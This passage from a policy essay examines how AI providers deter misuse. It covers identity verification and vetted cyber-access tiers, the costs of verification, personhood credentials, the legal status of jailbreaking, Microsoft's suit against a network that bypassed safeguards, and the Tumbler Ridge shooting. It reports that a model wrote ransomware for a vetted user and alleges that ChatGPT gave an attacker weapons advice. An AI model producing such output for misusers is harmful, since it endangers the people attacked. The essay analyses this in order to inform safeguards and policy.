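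All of these figures depend on the 5 per cent detection rate, which an identity check doesn't raise by itself. A misuser whom no monitor notices is no more likely to be punished with a verified account than with an anonymous one. Verification may still deter some people whom the monitors would never have caught, because being asked for a passport and a selfie could make them feel at greater risk. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published figures on whether misuse fell among the users it verified.

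Verifying a user's identity also does not reveal their intent. The people using the chikungunya platform really were life scientists, and their passports would not have shown what they planned to do.

### From a phone number to a background check

The weakest common check is a code sent to a phone. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, the company no longer requires this check for a new ChatGPT account, though developers still need it to create their first API key. Google lets users borrow a friend's or relative's number but limits how many accounts can be created with each number, according to its *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services*. Phone checks limit the supply of accounts without establishing who holds them. A payment card is somewhat better because a bank has usually checked the holder, but the card may be stolen.

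A document check with a selfie is much stronger. Software examines the document for signs of forgery, then compares its portrait with a live picture of the user's face. Vetting goes further and covers what the person does, for whom, and why they need the model.

Google lets users verify their accounts in several ways, which vary by account and region: a text message, a device check, a short selfie video, a government ID or another account holder who vouches for them. Someone who fails the selfie check twice has to wait 30 days. If the selfie or ID shows that the same person broke Google's rules on another account, they first have to win an appeal over that violation. Users who refuse to verify keep their accounts but go without the features that abusers favour, though Google may still grant them those features later.

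### What the AI companies ask for

Anthropic asks only some users for identity documents, for instance when they try to use certain capabilities or during what the company calls routine integrity checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, these users need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them when necessary, such as to review an appeal, but keeps no copies. It says it does not train models on them.

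Security professionals whose work the filters block can apply for more access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, which replaced a single level of access in October:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response | Organisations and individuals | No default limit; individual approval covers one person | Two days |
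| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, with delays |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None, because the US government takes part in each review |

The required proof gets harder to provide with each tier. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic also keeps members' data by default to watch for misuse. The programme therefore relaxes model hardening for people who accept closer monitoring and heavier sanctions.

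OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a similar pilot in February, because the wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is for defence or attack. The scheme now has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants go through a government ID check, know-your-customer checks and an assessment of signals such as device health.

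Individuals also need a physical security key, a small device that they plug in or tap when they log in. The key protects against account theft, since an ID check when the account is opened can't show who is using it later. Verified accounts are worth more to thieves than ordinary ones because their safeguards are relaxed.

OpenAI has tightened its verification rules for other users of its API. In April 2025, one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, Singh reported in the *Business Standard*. That rule alone would have let a banned person return with the same passport after three months. An individual can now verify only one account or organisation, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*.

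Google's equivalent for security work is for organisations. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced it in September with more than 650 partners and gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct (Google DeepMind, *Fairwind Program*), and partners must track which employees use the model.

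Vetting can still fail. In April 2026, a security practitioner applied to an earlier version of Anthropic's programme and was approved within days. The approval excluded ransomware, but Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote some anyway. Helton called the verification process "not exactly robust". This was one person's test of a model and a programme that Anthropic has since changed, but it points to a general risk. When a provider relaxes its filters for approved users, a misuser approved by mistake gets more help from the model than before. OpenAI's *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber* says that the company's checks will probably not prevent all misuse.

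### Government demands

The companies designed these schemes themselves, but governments have begun to push for checks of their own. The GUARD Act, a US bill that a Senate committee sent to the full chamber on May 11, 2026, would require chatbot companies to verify their users' ages (US Congress, 2026). IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* reports that typing in a date of birth would not be enough. The bill aims to protect children rather than catch misusers. A company can in principle check someone's age without learning their name, but in practice many would probably ask for the same documents.

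The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came closer to requiring identity checks. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Providers that introduce identity checks to stop banned people from returning could easily end up using them to exclude foreigners.

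Some researchers propose checking companies that rent large amounts of computing power to train models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a natural extension of the success of know-your-customer checks in finance.

### How well the checks work in banking

The figures show little evidence of that success. Banks have verified their customers for decades under rules based on international standards. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) summarises the main standard, which requires a bank to confirm a client's identity, find out who ultimately owns a corporate client, and understand the purpose of the account. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of it, probably nearer 0.2 per cent. Europol later found that European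 Union countries confiscated about 1.1 per cent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014. In a 2020 article on anti-money-laundering policy, Ronald Pol estimated that compliance cost banks and other businesses more than a hundred times what governments recovered.

The amount of money recovered is a poor measure of how much laundering bank checks deter. A thief who gives up because no bank will open an account leaves nothing to confiscate, and the total amount laundered is itself a rough guess. The recovery figures therefore don't prove that bank checks fail, but anyone who cites banking as a proven model for AI is relying on deterrence that nobody has measured well.

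There is better evidence on whether the checks take place at all. For their 2012 report, *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of company-formation firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for none. The study did not test banks, but a bank that can't see who is behind a company has verified only the company's registered name. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the same problem for companies that sell AI chips, because screening software with incomplete data may miss sophisticated buyers behind complex corporate structures.

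AI providers' identity checks are likely to be weakest for business customers, because one approved organisation can give access to many people whom the provider never checks, as the chikungunya platform did. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid members of their security programmes to pass on access without permission, but they need detection to find out when someone does.

Bank checks also exclude lawful customers. In the World Bank's 2017 Global Findex survey, about 1.7 billion adults had no account, and roughly a fifth of them gave a lack of documents as one reason, though some would have gone without an account anyway because, for example, they had too little money to save. Banks have also dropped entire groups of customers who bring in little revenue and a lot of legal risk. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported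 trouble with their banks. An AI provider that earns $20 a month from each virologist, and might face a lawsuit over one of them, has a similar reason to drop them all.

Knowing a customer's identity may help an AI provider more than it helps a bank, because the provider can often read what the customer is trying to do, while the bank sees sums and recipients.

### People who can't pass the check

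The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Roughly half were children, and most lived in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. Few of them pay for a chatbot today, so a passport check would turn away far fewer than 850 million people, but it would turn away more as AI spreads.

People who have an ID can still fail verification. Anthropic and OpenAI both reject digital driving licences and temporary paper cards, and OpenAI also rejects expired documents. On OpenAI's user forum, in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a person in Saudi Arabia, a country OpenAI supports, describes failing about ten times with an identity card and a passport. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, the developer Chenchaohsun reports that verification locked after software misread the language of a document. Forum posts can't show how common such failures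 are, because people who pass the check have little reason to post.

Face matching adds errors of its own. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-recognition algorithms. When comparing one picture with another, many of them wrongly matched two different Asian or African American people 10 to 100 times as often as two different white people. A false match lets an impostor through, such as a thief using a stolen passport, and the immediate victim is the passport's owner. The finding is therefore not proof that selfie checks lock out minorities, although people often cite it that way. Honest users get locked out when the software fails to match two pictures of the same person, and NIST found smaller differences between groups in that error.

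False matches become a danger to honest users when a provider searches for banned people who have come back. If it compares a new selfie with M stored faces, and each comparison has a chance f of a false match, the chance that an innocent person matches at least one banned user is

1 − (1 − f)ᴹ

If 100,000 faces are banned and the false-match rate f is one in ten million per comparison, an innocent user has about a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly matched to at least one of them. For a group with ten times the false-match rate the chance is nearly 10 per cent, and with a hundred times the rate it is 63 per cent. NIST found no detectable gap between groups in some search algorithms, so these figures overstate the problem for the best software. A provider could also have a person examine each match before acting on it. But a provider that buys a cheap algorithm and acts on its matches without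 review could ban people largely because of their ethnicity.

Nationality can affect who keeps access even when the identity check works perfectly. Most of the Russian passport holders who complained in October 2026 lost their accounts immediately after uploading their passports. Meduza reported that one of them was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available, and had paid for a subscription two days earlier. Others were in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's published policy restricts access by country and region and does not mention citizenship.

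The cause is still unclear. A user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic attributed the ban to signs of policy violations that its staff had reviewed, but didn't name any violations. Some people with Chinese passports passed the same check, although Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China either, so a ban on citizens of unsupported countries would not explain every case. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independent evidence that nationality alone was responsible, and Anthropic had not explained the bans when the two outlets reported on them. Users who lose their accounts just after submitting a passport still have good reason to suspect that the passport was the cause.

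Vetted access also shuts out competent people who have no institution. Independent security researchers can get Defense Access from Anthropic, but not the tier for authorised penetration testing. Independent biologists have less access. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to show an organisational affiliation and a purpose that fits the institution's mission. According to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, OpenAI's more specialised biology model is open to eligible business customers, with a separate plan for academic laboratories at US universities. A retired virologist can't qualify for either programme as an individual, and a university laboratory in Nairobi can't use the academic plan.

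Location can also disqualify an organisation. An earlier October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the legal environment among its criteria, along with the risk that someone could force an organisation to share its access. It also commits Anthropic to more caution toward organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible precautions against diversion, but they can exclude an honest company because of national laws it cannot change.

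People whom OpenAI turns away may never learn why. OpenAI says its support staff can't overrule a Daybreak verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. It has also admitted that a technical fault in its process led it to remove some verified individuals' access. It apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee that they would regain access.

### Stored documents

Every identity check creates records that someone can steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside customer-service company might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. Three months earlier, hackers had taken about 13,000 selfies and identity photos from Tea, an app on which women exchange warnings about men they have dated. Tea had promised in its privacy policy to delete verification photos.

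A stolen password takes a minute to change, but a passport takes weeks to replace and a face can't be replaced. Geudens (2026), in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, argues that governments make people hand over the information that security experts tell them to protect. Geudens cites a breach of personal data on about 1.2 million people in 82 Belgian municipalities, through a company that served their recycling centres. The breach shows that a minor contractor can hold data on a large population, though it did not come from a know-your-customer check.

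Using a specialist such as Persona keeps identity documents off the AI provider's systems. The specialist may also protect them better than dozens of separate companies would. But it holds documents from many services in one place, so a single successful attack could do far more damage.

### The case for anonymity

The civil-liberties objection applies even if no data leaks. People ask chatbots about things they would not tell a friend, such as how to leave a violent husband, where to get an abortion, or whether to report an employer's crimes. A verified account attaches a legal name to those conversations. The provider may not want to look at them, but a government can order it to, and Anthropic says it will disclose identity data when valid legal process requires it. In a country that punishes homosexuality or criticism of the ruler, the log of a verified account could be enough to convict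 someone.

Universal verification also treats every user as a suspect in order to find a few criminals, whereas police in a free country generally need some reason to search a person's papers. People who know they could be watched may avoid lawful subjects. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics dropped after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance, even though reading them was legal and most readers presumably had nothing to hide.

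From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. The share of comments that were malicious fell by less than one percentage point in the first year, according to the country's communications regulator. In 2011, hackers stole personal data on about 35 million users of the portal Nate and its social network, Cyworld. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law in 2012, finding no clear fall in illegal posts and noting that users had gone to foreign sites. Verification might reduce private requests for malware more than it reduced public insults, because the offence is more serious, but South Korean users lost privacy for very little benefit.

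Opponents also doubt that checks will stay limited. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* quotes Jibran Ludwig of the campaign group Fight for the Future, who called the GUARD Act "a Trojan horse for universal online ID checks". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that the bill would make companies verify every user and could apply to search engines that use AI. The most dangerous misusers, such as state operators, are also the best able to obtain convincing identity documents, so honest users would bear most of the burden.

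### Checking only for dangerous capabilities

Most supporters of verification would let people use ordinary functions anonymously and ask for identification only when someone wants help with, say, exploit development or virology. This can greatly reduce the number of honest people excluded for each misuser stopped. Suppose that any check shuts out 2 per cent of honest users and stops half of the misusers. On a service with 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are misusers, a universal check excludes about 2 million honest people and stops 500 misusers, or 4,000 exclusions for each misuser stopped. If only 100,000 people want the dangerous capability, and 100 of them are misusers, checking only those people excludes about 2,000 honest users and stops 50 misusers, or 40 exclusions for each.

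It is hard to decide which requests should require an identity check. If a passport check had applied wherever Fable 5's original biology filter did, people asking about their own lab results would have had to show a passport. Companies may also require checks for more requests as models improve or regulators grow nervous. Even a targeted check doesn't help independent virologists, because they are the kind of people it targets.

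### Other ways to prove trustworthiness

A provider could accept evidence other than a passport, such as a long record of harmless use, a reference from a known researcher or a history of responsibly reported security flaws. Under Google's vouching system, a person who vouches for a newcomer risks having their own account restricted if the newcomer breaks the rules. Vouching could help a refugee or a rural student who has no papers but knows someone with an account in good standing.

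Vouching also favours well-connected people. An isolated dissident may have nobody to ask, and acquaintances may hesitate to risk their own accounts for a toxicologist whose innocent work keeps triggering filters. A good record shows only that a person has behaved well so far or has not yet attracted attention.

### Deleting the documents

Providers could reduce the risk of leaks by deleting the pictures as soon as a check was complete and keeping only a note that the person had passed. But a provider that wants to recognise a banned person later has to keep some identifying data. It could store a hash of the passport number, computed with a secret key so that a thief who took only the list of hashes could not recover the numbers. A hash without a key would offer little protection, because a computer could quickly try every possible passport number.

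A person who renews a passport and gets a new number would still go unrecognised. To recognise them, the provider would have to keep a name and date of birth or a facial template, which are more sensitive. Deletion also makes it harder to review an appeal or support a prosecution. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has kept its promise to delete, as Tea's users discovered.

### Proving uniqueness without a name

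The most ambitious alternative would let a person prove that they are real, and have only one account, without saying who they are. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues set out this idea in 2024 under the name "personhood credentials". An issuer, such as a government office, checks the person once and signs a secret number k that stays on the person's phone. When the person joins a service, the phone computes a pseudonym

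n = F(k, service)

where F is a function that always gives the same result for the same inputs but doesn't reveal k. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that shows an approved issuer signed k without disclosing k or the person's name. If the provider bans n, the person can't get a second pseudonym for that service from the same credential. Another service would see a different n, so the two companies couldn't combine their records of the person.

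Pseudonymous credentials would give the provider most of a passport check's power to keep banned users out, without requiring it to store passports. They would still shut out people who lack the documents the issuer requires, and people could lend, sell or steal them. Companies could no longer warn each other about banned users, because each would know the person under a different pseudonym. An innocent person banned by mistake could not simply open a new account, so a provider that adopted these credentials would need a much better appeals process.

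Police also cannot question someone they know only by a pseudonym. One compromise is to let the issuer reveal the name under a court order. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes something similar for AI agents that do business online. The other party would normally see only a registered company, but investigators could later require the name of the human behind it. This may be enough protection for a researcher worried about leaks, but a dissident would have to trust the courts that can order the disclosure.

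## Legal consequences: lawsuits, police referrals and prosecutions

A provider can close an account, but only a court can fine or imprison someone. A court could do so for the harm that follows a jailbreak, which is usually unlawful, and possibly for the jailbreak itself, though it is doubtful that jailbreaking alone is unlawful. Some legislators want heavier sentences for people who use AI to commit a crime.

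### Whether jailbreaking is unlawful

The big providers' terms of service forbid users from bypassing safeguards, so a jailbreak is usually a breach of contract. That gives the provider a clear right to close the account. The provider can also sue, but a court would normally ask how much the breach had cost it, and one forbidden answer costs the provider almost nothing.

A jailbreak is a crime in the US only if it breaks some more general law. The obvious candidate is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. That broke his department's rules, but the Court held that it did not violate the CFAA, because he was entitled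 to use the database. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, so someone who is allowed to use a system doesn't violate the Act by using that access for a bad reason.

Most jailbreakers are probably in Van Buren's position, since they have an account and use it for something the provider forbids. A prosecutor could reply that a filter is also a gate, and that the jailbreaker gets past it to obtain information they have no right to. But the Court was thinking of files, folders and databases that are off limits, whereas a model composes its answers on request. The Court also left open whether a gate has to be technical or can be a written rule. No US appeals court seems to have decided how the ruling applies to jailbreaks.

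A provider probably has a better case against a user who returns after an explicit ban notice than it had against the same person's first jailbreak. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop. A later court might limit that decision in light of *Van Buren*.

Jailbreaking might also violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. In 2024 researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption to test AI models for bias and similar faults. The Office refused, largely because it wasn't convinced that the DMCA covered their methods. It thought the companies' terms and account bans were the real obstacle to their research.

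### Safe harbours for researchers

This uncertainty is a serious concern for researchers who have an employer and a reputation and do not want to become a legal test case, but it hardly matters to fraudsters, who are breaking other laws anyway.

US researchers have some protection already. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. But the department can withdraw that policy at any time, and the policy doesn't stop companies from suing under the CFAA. It is also unclear whether getting a chatbot to produce racist abuse counts as finding a "security" flaw.

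Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader arrangement in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies would promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. They would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, which is the more likely penalty in practice. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

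Any misuser could claim to be a researcher. For lawsuits, a court or company can judge that claim afterwards by whether the person reported the flaw promptly and kept the dangerous output to themselves. The claim is harder to judge for bans, because monitors flag the traffic before there is any report to consider. Registering researchers in advance would solve that problem, but vetting schemes tend to leave out independent researchers.

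A company's promise of safe harbour does not protect testers when the output itself is illegal. Someone who tests whether a model will produce sexual images of children commits a serious crime if it does. Only a legislature can grant protection in that case. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers check models for this ability without risking prosecution.

### Suing and prosecuting misusers

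Microsoft's lawsuit against a network it calls Storm-2139 is the clearest attempt so far to use the courts against people who bypass AI safeguards. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes developers who built the tools, resellers who supplied them and customers who used them, often to make sexual images of celebrities. The network gained access with credentials stolen from Microsoft's customers.

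Microsoft first sued ten unidentified people, in a case that the docket in Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates to December 19, 2024. By February 2025 it had named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the US but did not name them, to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was also preparing referrals to police in several countries. No conviction seems to have followed.

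The case is a poor test of whether jailbreaking is illegal. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) relies on the CFAA, the DMCA, trademark law, racketeering law and two Virginia claims. The stolen credentials make the CFAA claim far easier to bring than it would be against a paying customer. Microsoft also sued three users who had gained access but did not appear to have made anything that violated its content rules.

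Microsoft's lawsuit is better evidence about deterrence, though still weak. After a judge let Microsoft seize a website the network depended on, members speculated about who would be named and what would happen to them. Some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and others published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft considers this a powerful deterrent effect. The members were clearly alarmed, but Microsoft did not report how much misuse occurred before and after the seizure, and booter operators often returned within days of a seizure. One informant told the lawyers that a single reselling service had more than 3,500 users. If that is right, the seven end users Microsoft sued were at most one in 500 of that service's customers.

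Criminal courts have mostly dealt with AI misuse under ordinary laws. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court gave a 25-year-old man from Kawasaki a three-year prison sentence, suspended for four years, for creating malware with the help of several AI services. He had no technical background and said he hoped to make money from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Nobody reported any damage from his program, but Japan could convict him because it punishes people for creating a virus, whereas US federal law mainly punishes sending one or breaking into computers. Police reportedly found the program while investigating him for something else, so the AI providers' monitoring played no part.

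In December 2025 Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old over a cyberattack on a chain of internet cafés that may have exposed data on about seven million customers. They said he had used ChatGPT to help with the program used in the attack. Japan generally handles juvenile cases in closed family courts, so the outcome may never become public.

Identifying the person responsible does not guarantee a conviction when the law was written for other conduct. In January 2024, Steven Kramer, an American political consultant, commissioned automated calls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. Nobody disputed that he was behind the calls, and the federal communications regulator fined him $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of every criminal charge in June 2025.

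Legislators can fill gaps in the law. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish sexual images of a real person without consent, including images made with AI. In April 2026 an Ohio man became the first person convicted under the act, after pleading guilty to that offence and to cyberstalking.

None of these prosecutions required a court to decide whether a jailbreak is a crime. They also can't show how likely someone who misuses a model is to face charges, because they are only the cases that reached the news.

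### Heavier sentences for using AI

In early 2024 Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said that prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences for crimes that AI had made more dangerous. They can already seek longer sentences in fraud cases that involve "sophisticated means", for which federal guidelines typically lengthen the recommended range by about a quarter. This adjustment is awkward to apply to AI, because a swindler who asks a chatbot to write 10,000 personalised emails can run an elaborate scheme without much sophistication.

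Several bills in Congress would increase penalties for offences that involve AI. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced in November 2025, would raise the maximum fines for fraud and money laundering committed with AI, in some cases to $2 million, with prison terms of up to 20 or 30 years. Wire fraud, the usual charge for online scams, already carries up to 20 years, or 30 if it affects a bank, so for that offence the bill would mainly raise the fine. The QUIET Act would double penalties for robocalls that use AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. Neither bill seems to have become law by early December 2026, and each will lapse if Congress has not passed it before a new Congress meets in January 2027.

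The sentencing guidelines already recommend longer terms when a fraud causes larger losses, so a swindler who uses AI to steal more risks a longer sentence. This weakens the best argument for these bills, which is that AI lets one offender reach far more victims. An extra penalty for using AI would punish the method on top of the result. As more people use AI for routine writing, the penalty would also apply to nearly every fraud, even those where the defendant only used a chatbot to correct spelling.

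An extra penalty for deliberately bypassing a safeguard would be better targeted, since it would spare that defendant. But it would barely increase the risk of being caught, and lengthening already long sentences seems to deter few people.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI flagged violent content and chose not to report it, and that case has done more than any other to change the debate about police involvement. The case did not involve a known jailbreak.

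In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who was describing scenarios of gun violence. Mother Jones (2026) reported that staff debated whether to tell the police, and that company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account. The user, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then used a second account, which the company did not notice.

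According to the authorities, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home on February 10, 2026, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 others were injured.

In a February 26 letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that reviewers had not seen credible and imminent planning in June (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account to police under the new criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian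 police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

The second account disclosed in the letter is more awkward for OpenAI. The company already had a system for recognising people it had banned for violence, but it found the account only after the attacker's name became public. The ban had therefore failed to stop her, and OpenAI had not given anyone else the chance to stop her.

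O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI may have loosened its rule before the attack. If it did, it might have found this account by rechecking those it had banned under the old rule. Any provider that lowers its threshold should recheck its past bans, at least the most serious ones from the past year or two.

Others dispute OpenAI's account of its decision. Families of seven victims sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April, and people present at the school filed 30 more suits on September 2. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege investigators recommended calling the police and the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI calls that false and denies that politics or public relations played any part. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting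 the police.

In November, a further report alleged that ChatGPT had also given the attacker practical advice about weapons in the months before the shooting (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If this is true, the model's safeguards failed as well, and the case supports model hardening as much as police referral.

It is hard to know whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. Describing violence to a chatbot is not usually a crime, so the police might have had no grounds for an arrest, and eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. But Canadian courts can take guns away from someone who appears dangerous, even if that person has not committed an offence. A successful referral would have worked by removing the guns, since punishment rarely deters someone who is prepared to die.

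### What governments have done since

British Columbia hired lawyers in July to pursue OpenAI over its failure to notify the police (Government of British Columbia, 2026). In September the province sued the company in California, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The province's attorney general also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

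Lee, a lawyer, argues that the province chose the slower option by suing. The lawsuit depends on an untested duty of care and could take years, whereas the province could pass a law within a single legislative session requiring companies to report threats.

The federal government responded with Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, introduced on June 10. If a user expresses an intention to seriously hurt themselves or someone else, a large chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The bill doesn't require the company to call the police. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a new regulator would publish guidelines on when to notify the RCMP. Companies would also have to disclose any criteria they use to decide when to notify the RCMP.

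DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) puts the maximum administrative penalty at C$10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and the maximum criminal fine at C$20 million or 5 per cent. These penalties apply to companies and are mostly irrelevant to misusers. The firm expects the whole Act could take years to come into force. As of December 5, the bill was still in committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has also left dozens of important questions to later regulations, a choice that Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, expects it to have trouble defending.

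Florida has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman allegedly consulted ChatGPT.

### How readily to call the police

Very few people who write alarming things to a chatbot go on to hurt anyone. This makes it difficult for companies to report much more, even though it is natural to want them to after a massacre.

Suppose a provider's reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with disturbing violent content, and ten of those users will attack someone. A strict rule refers 200 accounts to the police, including three of the attackers. A looser rule refers 5,000, including eight of the attackers. The looser rule refers five more attackers and 4,795 more harmless people, or 959 harmless people for each extra attacker. These figures are invented, but any broad rule has this problem, for the same reason that most flags for rare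 offences are wrong.

OpenAI said it was cautious about referring users to police because officers turning up unannounced could harm young people, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. American schools already have some experience of this. In 2025 the Associated Press reported on Gaggle, software that scans what pupils write on school accounts. In Lawrence, Kansas, officials judged almost two-thirds of about 1,200 alerts over ten months to be non-issues. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl's family said police arrested her over a tasteless joke, strip-searched her and held her overnight.

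Flooding the police with reports also harms victims. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, and researchers at Stanford concluded in 2024 that officers were struggling to pick out the urgent cases from millions of reports. Violent chats would be harder to sort because a violent fantasy, unlike an image of abuse, usually isn't in itself evidence of a crime.

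Privacy advocates expect companies to report too much if the law pressures them to report. *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way* (Geist, 2026) argues that chats resemble searches, emails and texts, which Canadian lawmakers chose to protect from this kind of monitoring. Geist would start with a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies. In an *Epoch Times* article on the bill's AI provisions, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal charity, points out that a company can't interrupt every dangerous conversation without scanning all the others, and predicts that heavy fines will lead companies to report doubtful cases to the police. The government says the bill would not require services to monitor all harmful content proactively, but a chatbot probably couldn't comply with the crisis rule without some automated scanning.

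The incentives seem to favor reporting, since a company that fails to report a killer faces dozens of lawsuits but will rarely be sued for reporting a harmless teenager.

These objections apply more strongly to sending officers to a user's home than to telling a specialist police unit, which could check police records before anyone visits. After the Tumbler Ridge attack, the RCMP said that officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. OpenAI's reviewers could not have known that. Suppose one in 1,000 referred users is a future attacker, and attackers are 50 times as likely as the others to have a police record of that kind. The chance that a referred user with such a record is an attacker is then nearly 5 per cent, which is high enough to justify a conversation.

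A provider should probably have a lower threshold for sharing a case than the police have for acting on it. That would work only if the receiving unit had people trained to assess threats, referred most cases to health services or took them no further, and deleted the records it did not need. Without those limits, the police would build up files on thousands of people who had confided in a chatbot. OpenAI's revised rule, which drops the expectation of a stated target and time and adds expert review, looks like a reasonable compromise. Outsiders can't tell how it is working until OpenAI publishes how many users it refers and what the police find.

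### Jurisdiction and attribution

Police referrals are much less useful when the misuser lives abroad. Of the countries and territories where Microsoft located its four named defendants, only Britain has a working extradition arrangement with the US. Microsoft can win a judgment against someone in Iran, but it would struggle to collect any money.

Even bringing such a case in an American court takes a creative legal argument. Microsoft argues that Virginia has jurisdiction partly because the defendants used web addresses ending in .org and .net, which are administered by organisations based in Reston, Virginia. That may be enough to seize a website, but it doesn't bring the defendants to court.

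Jurisdiction can also complicate cases against providers. OpenAI has asked a US judge to send the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits to Canada, arguing that the police, doctors, school officials and much of the evidence are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a Californian subpoena (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). Meanwhile, it is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

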